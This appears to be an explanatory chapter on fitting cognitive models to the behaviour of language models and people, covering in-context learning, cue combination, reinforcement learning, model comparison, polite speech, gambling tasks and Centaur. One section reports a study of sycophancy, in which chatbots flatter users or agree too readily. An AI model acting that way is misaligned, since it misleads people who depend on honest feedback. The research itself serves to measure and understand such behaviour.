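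Wurgaft and colleagues had to fit only α, β and γ. They did this using the outputs of networks saved at various points in 11 training runs, and then predicted the outputs for combinations of N and D that they had left out. They repeated this while varying the width of the network, the length of the sequences and the dimensions of the tasks, covering 72 sets of conditions in total. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the outputs for linear regression and agreed with 92% of the classifications. For balls and urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97.

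They did all of this without the networks' weights, but they needed to know the training tasks and to have outputs from many stages of training, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model. The account covers only sequences from the training tasks, in settings where two predictors are enough. Park and colleagues found four predictors in a more complicated setting. A network whose outputs match a mixture of M and G also doesn't have to contain two separate predictors.

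### Weighing evidence by its reliability

If two sources of information disagree, the best estimate gives more weight to the more reliable one. In 2002 Ernst and Banks found that people do this when they combine sight and touch. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested whether models do it with text and images.

They gave nine models simple estimation tasks, with reasoning switched off where possible. Three of the tasks came as text, as an image or as both: finding the position of a marker on a line, comparing the lengths of two lines, and estimating the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the best weight for the text is

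w = (1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image)

where σ² is the variance of the estimates from one source alone. Suppose the estimates from images vary twice as widely as those from text, so that their variance is four times as large. The text should then get a weight of 0.8. If the text puts the marker at 0.40 and the image puts it at 0.60, the best combined estimate is 0.44.

When Ma and colleagues blurred the images in the line-length task, many of the models gave the images less weight, as the formula requires. But accurate models did not always combine the sources well. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect at the path task when it had only the text, so it should have nearly ignored the image when it had both. Instead, it gave the image too much weight.

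Llama 4 Maverick made smaller errors than the formula's combined estimate. The formula is optimal only among weighted averages, and a more flexible, non-linear rule fitted Maverick's answers better than any weighted average did, so its smaller errors don't mean it was better than optimal.

Ma and colleagues also examined whether models rely on prior expectations. People tend to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and some of the models did the same. A Bayesian explanation is that the answer is a weighted average of the true value x and an expected value m, or wx + (1 − w)m. But this formula is a straight line in x, and a model that simply tended to give middling answers would produce the same line.

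Ma and colleagues therefore looked for changes in w. A model should rely more on its expectations when the images are blurred or when it has seen more previous examples. They made five changes of this kind to each of three tasks. For each change, a model scored +1 if its reliance moved in the right direction and −1 if it moved in the wrong one. More accurate models generally scored higher. This is better evidence than a good fit under one condition, though one of the five changes was an instruction to "behave like a Bayesian observer", so a model could gain points there by following instructions.

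### Whether an optimality account can fit anything

Researchers who assume that a system is close to optimal can usually protect that assumption by revising the goal, environment or limits they assumed until their prediction matches the behaviour. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made a similar complaint in 1979 about colleagues who simply looked for another evolutionary explanation of a trait when one failed. McCoy and colleagues cite them and accept that explanations of this kind can mislead.

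The study of o1 is vulnerable to this objection. McCoy and colleagues wrote that training for reasoning might make o1 less sensitive to probability, while next-token prediction might keep it sensitive. They found both effects to some degree and concluded that the results were consistent with their approach. Only better performance on unlikely answers than on likely ones would clearly have counted against that approach.

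The predictions in McCoy and colleagues' original tests could more easily have been wrong, especially those that specified particular wrong answers. Some did fail. For example, GPT-4 was slightly better at counting emojis than letters, although letters are more common, and the researchers could not explain why. They also acknowledge that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to how likely a sentence is. So the results are good evidence that the statistics of text shape these models, but weaker evidence that next-token prediction in particular is responsible.

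The account of in-context learning seems even more open to criticism. Some earlier researchers called the general method non-Bayesian because memorising is the best strategy for the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues made the general method optimal by adding a preference for simplicity, and they acknowledge that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions.

Their defence is that other research on neural networks already supported both assumptions, and that the formula made new predictions. For example, the network should switch from G to M when η = 0, which happens at

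N* = [ ΔK(D)^β / (γ · ΔL(D)) ]^(1/(1−α))

The exponent is greater than 1. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the quantity in brackets would quadruple the training time before the switch. Wurgaft and colleagues correctly predicted that this time would grow faster than the number of tasks. The last two switches they observed came later than the formula predicted, which they attribute to how they reduced the size of the weight adjustments during training.

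The formula also contradicted an earlier claim by Raventós and colleagues that, with enough tasks, further training only brings a network closer to G. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even networks trained on enough tasks drifted slowly towards M. Because the formula ruled out the earlier claim, it could not have fitted every possible behaviour. However, Carroll and colleagues had derived a similar formula for the odds from a different theory. The successful predictions are therefore stronger evidence for a trade-off between loss and complexity than for Wurgaft and colleagues' explanation of where it comes from.

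## Fitting a process model to an AI system's choices

Rational analysis predicts what a system will tend to do, but it doesn't explain how the system gets from what it has just seen to its next choice. A process model is a cognitive model that specifies, step by step, how the system updates its internal variables and uses them to choose. Researchers fit the model to a record of the system's choices.

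Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe how psychologists do this. Researchers who study AI systems follow much the same steps:

1. Choose a task on which different processes would lead to different choices.
2. Write each process as a set of equations with a few free parameters.
3. Calculate the likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the choices the system actually made.
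4. Find the parameter values that make the likelihood as high as possible.
5. Compare the models, with a penalty for extra parameters.
6. Simulate data from known parameter values and check that fitting returns those values.
7. Simulate the task with the fitted model and check that it behaves as the system did.

### The task and the rival models

Wilson and Collins use a game with two slot machines. One pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%, but the player has to discover this over 1,000 choices. A very simple model of the player chooses at random. Another, called win-stay-lose-shift, repeats a choice that paid and switches after one that didn't, with occasional random choices. A third learns how much each machine is worth. A fourth ignores rewards and repeats whatever it has chosen often recently.

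A player who settles on the better machine and stays there could be learning or just repeating a habit. If the experimenter swaps the two machines halfway through, only a learner should move to the other one. Later statistical analysis cannot make up for a task that lacks such a test. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend simulating every model on the task before collecting data. They also warn that modelling rarely helps if simple statistics, such as how often players switch after a loss, show no sign of the process being modelled.

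A learning model needs to be compared with other models that could plausibly fit the player's choices better. Fitting better than random choice is weak evidence for the model, because almost any systematic pattern in the choices could produce that result.

### Three choices, worked through

The learning model is a simple form of Q-learning, the method DQN uses to learn Atari games. A play on a slot machine doesn't lead to a new situation, so the update involves only the reward r:

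new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the value never changes, and at 1 it equals the latest reward. A softmax rule then turns the values of machines A and B into a probability of choosing A:

P(A) = exp(βQ_A) / [exp(βQ_A) + exp(βQ_B)]

The number β is the inverse temperature. If it is 0, the player chooses at random. As it grows, the player more reliably chooses the machine with the higher value.

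Suppose a player chooses A and wins 1, chooses A again and wins nothing, and then chooses B and wins 1. Take α = 0.5, β = 2 and starting values of 0:

| Choice | Q_A before | Q_B before | Probability of this choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.731 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.378 | 1 |

The likelihood is the product of the three probabilities, about 0.138. Coin-flipping gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so these parameter values do only slightly better than chance. With hundreds of choices the product becomes tiny, so researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

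Other values give a higher likelihood. With α = 1, the first win raises Q_A to 1, and the probability of choosing A again approaches 1 as β grows without limit. The loss then returns Q_A to 0, level with Q_B, so the choice of B has a probability of 0.5. The likelihood approaches 0.25, and no values of α and β can exceed that. In most real problems, nobody can find the maximum by reasoning like this, and a search program may stop at values that are better than nearby values but not the best overall. *Neural variability in the default mode network compresses with increasing belief precision*, a brain-imaging study, fitted each model ten times and kept the best result.

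A model with more parameters can fit more patterns, including accidental ones. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, adds a penalty for this:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

where k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of choices and L is the highest likelihood the model can reach. Lower is better. Here are the scores for three of the models:

| Model | Free parameters | Highest likelihood | BIC |
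|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipping | 0 | 0.125 | 4.16 |
| Q-learning | 2 | 0.25 | 4.97 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0.5 | 2.48 |

Q-learning doubles the likelihood of the three choices compared with coin-flipping, but its BIC is still worse, so the choices don't support it. They don't rule it out either, because BIC approximates −2 times the logarithm of the evidence for a model, and a difference of 0.81 amounts to odds of only about 1.5 to 1 in favour of coin-flipping. *Ethnic discrimination unlearned*, a study of people playing a trust game, follows a guideline that treats BIC differences of 2 or less as uninformative. By that standard, even win-stay-lose-shift, which predicts the second and third choices perfectly, is not clearly better than coin-flipping.

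More data would change this quickly, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of n while the evidence grows roughly in proportion to n. If Q-learning gave each of 100 choices a typical probability of 0.6, its BIC would be 111.4, compared with 138.6 for coin-flipping.

### Whether the parameters mean anything

A good score doesn't guarantee that the parameter values are right. After the first win in the example, the probability of choosing A again depends only on α multiplied by β. A learning rate of 0.5 with an inverse temperature of 2 gives 0.731, and so does a learning rate of 0.1 with an inverse temperature of 10. Only the third choice can distinguish fast learning with more random choices from slow learning with more consistent choices, and a single choice is very weak evidence.

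Parameter recovery shows whether an experiment provides enough evidence to separate such cases. In *Autistic traits, but not schizotypy, predict increased weighting of sensory information*, researchers wanted to distinguish people who rely heavily on their senses from people who have weak expectations. They drew parameter values for 80 synthetic people and simulated 200 trials for each, the same number as for each real participant. If fitting the simulated data returns roughly the original values, the experiment can measure them. In *Dual process impairments in reinforcement learning and working memory systems*, a study of learning and anxiety, the correlation between original and recovered values was at least 0.80 for the two parameters of most interest. The study also simulated data from three models and fitted all three to each dataset, to check whether the comparison would identify the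 model that had generated it.

These checks use data generated by the model itself, so they test the fitting procedure rather than the theory, and they can succeed even if the real system works quite differently. To test the theory, researchers need to run the fitted model on the task and compare its behaviour with the system's. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* points out that this complements model comparison, since a model that cannot produce the effect of interest can be rejected even if it outperforms every other model in the comparison.

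### A model of polite speech

The slot-machine model assumes a single goal, winning, but people often have several goals. Someone whose friend has baked a terrible cake may want to be both truthful and kind. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) models how people choose their words in such situations. The speaker in the model also has a third goal, to appear to care about both truth and kindness.

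Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted this model to chatbots. The speaker has an opinion s, from 1 to 5 stars, and chooses a remark u. The usefulness of each remark is

U = ω_inf · ln P(s | u) + ω_soc · E[s | u] + ω_pre · ln P(φ | u)

The three weights add up to 1. P(s | u) is the probability the listener gives to the speaker's true opinion after hearing the remark. E[s | u] is the average number of stars the listener will infer, and it represents kindness because a higher rating is nicer to hear. φ is the balance the speaker wants to appear to have, where 1 means caring only about information and 0 only about kindness. P(φ | u) is how strongly the remark suggests that balance. The speaker chooses remarks with probabilities proportional to exp(cU), where c has the same effect as the inverse temperature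 in Q-learning.

The model calculates what a listener would infer in several layers. A literal listener takes each remark at face value. A simple speaker chooses remarks for that listener by weighing information against kindness. A more sophisticated listener knows that speakers do this, so on hearing "amazing" they consider both that the cake may be good and that the speaker may be being nice. The speaker in the equation chooses remarks for this listener.

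Some invented numbers show how the goals compete over a cake that deserves one star. Suppose first that the speaker gives information and kindness a weight of 0.5 each and ignores appearances:

| Remark | Listener's probability for one star | Average stars inferred | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 90% | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| "not amazing" | 30% | 2.1 | 0.45 |
| "amazing" | 1% | 4.9 | 0.15 |

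"Terrible" narrowly scores highest. The result changes if the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and "not amazing" makes the listener twice as likely as either other remark does to believe the speaker cares about both goals. This adds 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14, to the score of "not amazing" relative to the others, and it moves ahead of "terrible" by about 0.10. If c is 5, the speaker will say "not amazing" about 1.6 times as often as "terrible". Yoon and colleagues found that the model with all three goals explained people's choices better than versions with only some of them.

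### How Murthy and colleagues fitted it

Murthy and colleagues used the 13 situations from the human experiment, in which someone asks for an opinion of something such as a cake, a poem or a presentation. The prompt gave the speaker's true opinion in stars and eight possible remarks: "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" and the negation of each. The chatbot had to pick one, and the order of the options changed every time. Some prompts asked what a third person would say, some asked for advice on what the user should say, and some put the chatbot in the speaker's place.

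To use the equation, the researchers had to measure what the remarks mean to the system. They asked it separately whether, for example, someone who gave a cake two stars thought it was "not bad", and collected 52 yes-or-no answers for each combination of remark and rating. Without this step, a chatbot that understood "not bad" differently from most people might appear to have different values. Yoon and colleagues' model also applies a small penalty to longer remarks, because they take people more effort to say. Murthy and colleagues dropped this penalty because the chatbots were only choosing from a list.

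The researchers converted the answers for each star rating into 104 counts, to match the size of the portion of the data they used for fitting. If a chatbot chose "not good" for a one-star cake 32.3% of the time, that became 34 counts. The likelihood is the product of the model's probabilities for the remarks, with each probability included once per count. The researchers started from the assumption that all parameter values were equally plausible, then used a sampling program called Stan to find the range of values that fitted well, rather than a single best set.

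The fitted values were tested on answers held back from the fitting. Their predictions had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameter values drawn at random, so the fitted values do contain information about the chatbots. But both sets of values went into the same equation, so this test doesn't show that three goals describe a chatbot better than two, or better than a different process would.

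### Reasoning effort and flattery

The closed models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When given no instruction about goals, they presented themselves as more concerned with information if they reasoned before answering. Low reasoning effort raised φ, which ranges from 0 to 1, by about 0.23 compared with no reasoning, and medium effort raised it by about 0.21. Low and medium effort did not differ significantly.

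Reasoning may not be the whole cause, because the versions without reasoning were different models. They were Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash rather than 2.5, and ChatGPT-4o rather than o4-mini. Any other difference between the models in each pair could also have changed φ. The comparison between low and medium effort kept the model the same, and extra reasoning made no clear difference there.

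Telling the chatbots what to aim for had large and mostly sensible effects. Telling them to be informative raised ω_inf and φ, and telling them to make the listener feel good sharply lowered φ. The same goals affected people much less. For Yoon and colleagues' participants, φ was 0.49 when they tried to be informative, 0.37 when they tried to be kind and 0.36 when they tried to be both.

Murthy and colleagues also proposed a pattern of parameters for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them too readily. A sycophantic speaker should have a low φ, a high ω_pre, and low ω_inf and ω_soc, meaning that it gives a lot of weight to looking kind and little to being informative or to the listener's feelings. All three companies' models showed this pattern when instructed to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, and the largest change came between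 no reasoning and low reasoning effort.

This description is more precise than "flattering", and it distinguishes kindness from the appearance of kindness. But the chatbots were following instructions, so a better test would be to fit the model to a chatbot that flatters without being told to. Murthy and colleagues suggest fitting it to language models that researchers have deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

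### Watching the values change in training

With open models, Murthy and colleagues could fit the equation repeatedly during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer some answers over others, using each of two preference datasets with each of two training methods, for eight combinations in total. The UltraFeedback dataset emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF emphasises being helpful and harmless. The PPO method rewards answers that a separate scoring model rates highly, while DPO learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers.

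The weights moved most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to a higher ω_inf and HH-RLHF to a higher ω_soc, as their contents suggest. But the starting model mattered more than the preference dataset or the training method. Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama throughout, and the two did not converge. Someone who wants a blunter or gentler chatbot may therefore also have to consider its earlier training.

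The experiment may understate the effect of the method. Each run went through the data only once, and the scoring model for PPO had learned from parts of both collections. Murthy and colleagues also acknowledge that the three goals come from research on people and may not be the best ones for describing a chatbot. The fitting program will return weights for these three goals even if others would describe the chatbot better.

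### Gambling tasks

Most process models of this kind come from research on people, so researchers can fit the same equations to both and compare the parameters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, did this with 360 people and five language models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They used three well-known tasks:

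| Task | What the player does | Parameters of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa Gambling Task | Draws from four decks, two of which lose out in the long run | Learning rate, consistency, sensitivity to outcomes, loss aversion |
| Cambridge Gambling Task | Guesses whether a coin is in a red or a blue box, and bets on it | Colour bias, distortion of probabilities, risk aversion, consistency |
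| Wisconsin Card Sorting Task | Matches cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning | Sensitivity to reward, sensitivity to punishment, consistency |

The language models usually scored higher than people. On the Iowa task, all five models also had higher learning rates, greater sensitivity to outcomes and more consistent choices. The name "learning rate" is misleading here, because a higher rate in Li and colleagues' model means relying more on everything that has happened so far, whereas in the Q-learning example it means giving more weight to the latest outcome.

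In the Cambridge task, all five language models seemed to distort probabilities, treating likely outcomes as even likelier than they were. They also chose the more common colour almost every time, whether the boxes were split 9 to 1 or 6 to 4. A system that followed the rule "pick the more common colour" would make the same choices without misjudging any probability.

The bets differed more clearly. People bet cautiously at 6 to 4 and raised their bets as the odds improved. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds. This is close to the strategy with the highest expected score, although a player who guesses wrong once loses nearly everything. Li and colleagues treat the lack of adjustment as a sign of non-human thinking, and note that it is a marker of several psychiatric conditions in people. In a language model, it could just as well come from a literal reading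 of the instruction to score points.

Li and colleagues report that their parameter estimates had converged, meaning that separate runs of the sampling program gave similar estimates. Convergence is necessary, but it is a weaker check than parameter recovery, because runs can give similar estimates even when the data barely constrain them. Li and colleagues also varied the prompts, scoring and sampling temperature for GPT-4o, and its pattern of decisions stayed much the same.

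### Gathering evidence and using it

A low score on the Iowa task could mean that a player explored the decks badly or drew the wrong conclusions from them. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that separates the two. Three of its four buttons show red half the time, and the fourth shows red 90% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, then has to name the biased one, and only that answer is scored.

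Bayes' rule gives the ideal belief after every press. Each button starts with a probability of 25%. One red result raises the probability for the button that produced it to 37.5%, and a second from the same button raises it to about 52%. To divide the player's loss into two parts, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have found the answer from the evidence the player collected. The inference loss is the gap between this rate and the player's own success rate. The sampling loss is the gap between the ideal reasoner's rate and an ideal player's success rate.

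People succeeded in about 61% of games and an ideal player in 67.8%. Across eight language models, extended reasoning reduced the inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but the sampling loss by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model still had a higher sampling loss than people.

To explain the differences, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a process model that starts from the ideal beliefs and allows specific departures from them. One parameter, λ, controls memory. When λ is positive, evidence from d rounds ago counts for exp(−λd) of its full value, so with λ = 0.5, evidence from two rounds ago counts for 37%. When λ is negative, early evidence counts most. Another parameter, κ, controls how strictly the final answer follows the evidence. With perfect memory and no favourite button, the probability of naming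 a button is proportional to its ideal belief raised to the power κ. A player who is 52% sure of one button, with the rest split equally among the others, names it 52% of the time if κ is 1 and 92% of the time if κ is 3. Further parameters cover favourite buttons, the habit of pressing the same button again and attempts to press unavailable ones.

With extended reasoning, λ moved towards zero and κ rose, meaning that the models used more of the evidence and followed it more strictly. This accounts for the drop in inference loss. Differences in κ alone explained 63% of the variation in that loss among language models.

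These checks were more thorough than those in the polite-speech study. The fitted model predicted held-back choices better than a record of how often each player made each choice, for all 38 players and conditions. Fitting simulated data returned the right parameters, except that λ can't be reliably recovered when a player's choices are nearly random. In that case κ is close to zero and the evidence hardly affects the answer, so almost any value of λ fits equally well. Simulated games also reproduced the players' losses, with a correlation of 0.95 for inference and 0.75 for sampling. The model therefore explains how players use evidence better than it explains how they look for it, and language models and people differ most in how they look for it. Guiomar and colleagues also compared the fitted variables with activations in an open model, but found only correlations.

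### Reasoning about an opponent

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, fitted process models to the choices that people and language models made in games against an opponent. Mentalisation means working out what others believe and intend, and using this to decide what to do. In one game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored better as its computer opponent became more sophisticated, while people and DeepSeek scored worse. The parameters of the selected models were recovered well from simulated data.

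The other game exposed more problems. The player is an employee who chooses each day whether to work or shirk, and a computer program plays an employer who chooses whether to inspect. Working is the better choice on days with an inspection, and shirking is better on the others. Sohail and colleagues compared four accounts of how a player might choose over 150 rounds:

- A reinforcement learner repeats whatever has paid off and ignores the employer.
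- A player using fictitious play tracks how often the employer inspects and responds to that.
- A player using influence play also considers how their own choices will change what the employer expects.
- An equilibrium player works at a fixed rate and learns nothing.

Each account's score was an estimate of how well it would predict choices left out of the fitting. This discourages needless complexity without counting parameters, since a model that has fitted noise in the data will predict new choices badly. Influence play scored best for people and GPT-5, and reinforcement learning scored best for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1. When these two models were prompted to predict the employer's move first, the best-scoring account changed to fictitious play for DeepSeek and to influence play for GPT-4.1. Some of that change may come directly from the prompt, because the more sophisticated accounts describe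 players who form an expectation and respond to it.

With people, researchers can check what a parameter means by comparing individuals. Participants who gave more weight to their influence on the employer should switch between working and shirking more often and earn more, and they did. The same check was of little use for the language models. Each group of 50 or 100 "participants" consisted of runs of one model with one prompt, and for most groups the researchers had set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible. The fitted parameters hardly varied from run to run, so there was little variation to relate to switching or earnings. Sohail and colleagues conclude that the relationships between the parameters and these outcomes can be interpreted only for people.

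They then let each winning model play the game by itself. They accepted a result if at least 97.5% of the simulated averages came within 5 percentage points of the real one:

| Player | Winning model | Worked: real / simulated | Switched: real / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 33.6% / 35.2% | 45.5% / 47.9% |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 1.4% / 66.2% | 0.4% / 6.6% |
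| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 4.8% / 59.1% | 4.4% / 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | Influence play | 46.6% / 43.6% | 69.6% / 68.7% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34.3% / 32.4% | 53.1% / 42.6% |

DeepSeek almost never worked, but the reinforcement learner that won the model comparison worked in two thirds of the simulated rounds. In the comparison, it predicted each choice from DeepSeek's real history, which consisted almost entirely of shirking. In the simulation, its choices depended on its own earlier ones, and its rate of working slowly rose. Good predictions therefore do not guarantee realistic behaviour, which is the reason *Altered predictive control during memory suppression in PTSD* gives for testing models by simulation.

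A comparison also selects a best model even if every candidate is wrong. DeepSeek shirked regardless of what happened, which is hardly learning from rewards, so calling it a reinforcement learner would have been a poor summary of its behaviour. Influence play described GPT-5 much better. It reproduced how often GPT-5 worked and how much it earned, but the simulated players switched choices in about 43% of rounds and GPT-5 switched in 53%, so the model still misses something about when GPT-5 switches.

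## Why matching behaviour does not settle the mechanism

A process model can pass every test based on a system's choices and still describe the wrong process. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same process to produce those outputs. A cognitive model describes a process, so it has to be strongly equivalent to its target, but matching choices are direct evidence only of weak equivalence.

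Suppose one program multiplies 6 by 17 by adding up six 17s, and another looks up the answer in a table. They always give the same answers. A researcher could tell them apart by timing them, because the adding program takes longer to add nine 17s than six. Psychologists record response times for the same reason. But a third program could look up the answer and then wait longer for larger numbers. It would match the adding program's answers and times without doing any addition.

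Strong equivalence can't require a match in every detail. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) cites Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. A modeller has to choose a level of description, usually the algorithm, and look for a match there.

### Two searches with the same response times

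In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a short list of digits, then showed them a single digit and asked whether it had been on the list. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, whether the answer was yes or no. Like Collins and Quillian, Sternberg took the constant increase as a sign of separate steps of equal length, and he concluded that people compare the new digit with the remembered ones one at a time.

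In the early 1970s James Townsend, a mathematical psychologist, showed that people could produce the same line by comparing all the digits at once. Suppose the mind has a fixed capacity for comparisons, and a single comparison at full capacity takes 40 milliseconds on average. Suppose also that the durations vary randomly, and that a comparison is no closer to finishing because it has been running for a while. With two digits, each comparison gets half the capacity and would take 80 milliseconds on average at that rate. The first to finish takes 40 milliseconds on average. The other then gets the full capacity and needs another 40 on average, so the average total is 80, the same as if the comparisons had happened one after the other.

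| Digits | One at a time | All at once, sharing a fixed capacity | All at once, each at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 80 ms | 80 ms | 60 ms |
| 3 | 120 ms | 120 ms | 73 ms |
| 4 | 160 ms | 160 ms | 83 ms |

Psychologists call this mimicry. In this version, both searches produce the same spread of response times, not just the same average, so collecting more response times would not tell them apart. The straight line does count against a search in which every comparison runs at full speed, because such a search would produce a curve.

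A different experiment might help show whether people check letters one at a time or together. In a visual search, a researcher could blur one letter so that it takes 20 milliseconds longer to check, and then blur two. If people check letters one at a time, the two delays add up to 40 milliseconds. If they check them together, each at full speed, the delays partly overlap. But if the checks share a fixed capacity, the delays still add up, because blurring adds the same amount of work. To detect sharing, the researcher might interrupt the search and ask about several letters. Someone who checks letters one at a time should know a lot about some and nothing about the rest, while someone who checks them together might know a little about all of them.

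The same problem affects the visual searches that Wick used to compare people with language models. In people, each extra item adds more time when the target is absent than when it is present. An item-by-item search would produce this pattern, but so would a search that examines all items at once, divides a shared capacity among them, and stops when it finds the target.

### Anderson's argument about mental images

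John Anderson, a cognitive psychologist, made the problem much more general in 1978. At the time, psychologists were arguing about mental images. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had found in 1971 that people took longer to recognise two drawings as the same object when the difference in angle was larger, as though they were turning a picture in their heads at a steady speed. Stephen Kosslyn thought that mental images were like pictures, while Zenon Pylyshyn thought they were more like lists of statements.

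Anderson argued that behaviour could not settle this. Take a theory in which the mind holds a picture I, and a process R turns it by one degree. Let f be a translation from pictures into descriptions that loses no information, so that f⁻¹ turns a description back into its picture. A rival theory can store the description f(I) and use the process

R*(d) = f( R( f⁻¹(d) ) )

which converts a description d into a picture, turns it by one degree and describes the result. Applied to f(I), it gives f(R(I)). After 60 steps, the rival holds a description of exactly the picture that the original theory holds, so it can give the same answer after the same number of steps. Behaviour therefore tests a representation only in combination with a process, as it did for the canary model's hierarchy and its search.

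Frederick Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn published replies in 1979. One objection was that translating back and forth takes effort, so the rival might not match the original's response times. Another was that the rival predicts longer times for larger angles only because it copies a theory that already predicted them. These are good reasons to prefer the original theory to a rival built only to imitate it, but they are weaker against a rival that works directly on descriptions. For example, a program can rotate a list of coordinates with trigonometry, without drawing a picture.

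Pylyshyn also suggested testing whether changing people's beliefs about an object changes how long they take to imagine turning it. People know that real objects take longer to turn through larger angles, and they may simply reproduce this knowledge when asked to imagine turning one. If so, their response times should change with their beliefs. If the times depend on a fixed format in the brain, beliefs should make little difference.

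Anderson conceded that decisive physiological evidence could settle the matter. Researchers who have a network's weights can get that kind of evidence much more easily, although even with complete access, more than one account can still fit the evidence.

### Whether an explanation needs real parts

Philosophers disagree about whether a model can explain behaviour before anyone has found its parts in the system. Carl Craver, David Kaplan and Gualtiero Piccinini hold that a model explains only to the extent that it maps onto the mechanism. In 2011, Kaplan and Craver formally required that a model's variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and that the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. Piccinini and Craver argued in the same year that psychologists' functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms, with gaps for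 neuroscience to fill.

Models that predict well without explaining anything are the best evidence that matching behaviour does not settle the mechanism. Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets by combining circular motions that the planets do not actually follow. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) compares this with a recent experiment in which AI models learned to predict simulated orbits. The models were very accurate but failed on related physics tasks, which suggests that they had not learned the Newtonian laws behind the orbits.

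Robert Cummins and Daniel Weiskopf think the mapping requirement is too strict. Cummins holds that splitting an ability into simpler ones can be enough to explain it. Weiskopf argues that a cognitive model can describe real causes, and correctly predict what would happen if they changed, even if its parts do not correspond to identifiable parts of the brain. One functional part might be spread over many regions that also do other things. Different physical systems can also share a functional organisation. For example, "It adds up six 17s" explains why larger multipliers take longer on both a laptop and a mechanical calculator. A separate account of each machine's parts would leave out what the two machines have in common.

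Neither Cummins nor Weiskopf claims that matching behaviour is enough. Ptolemy's circles fail by Weiskopf's standard too, because they get the causes of planetary motion wrong. The two sides also disagree less if a "part" can be a pattern spread over many units, as Kästner and Crook allow. The remaining difference matters most to engineers, who have to know where in a network to intervene.

Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, place explanations on a scale from how-possibly explanations, which show how something could happen, to how-actually explanations, which identify the real mechanism. One of their examples is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The grid became segregated even when each counter needed only about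 a third of its neighbours to match. This undermined the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, but it did not show why any real city is segregated. Similarly, a process model that has only been compared with behaviour can refute the claim that no such process could produce the behaviour, but it can't show that the system uses that process.

### Centaur

Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, is the clearest case of accurate imitation by an unknown process. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe how they built it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They collected 160 experiments, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people, in a dataset called Psych-101 and wrote out each participant's session as text. They then used this text to further train Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion weights. They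 kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, to predict only the words that recorded a participant's response.

For the main test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and had it predict the choices of the rest. They also tried it on experiments that were not in the training data. The scores are averages of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better:

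| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, after training with two or with more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | No suitable model |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play some of the games by itself, a test that the reinforcement learner fitted to DeepSeek's choices had failed. In a game with two slot machines, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8.

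None of this shows how Centaur makes its predictions. "The goal is not prediction," the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told The New York Times (2025). "The goal is understanding." Marcel Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind.

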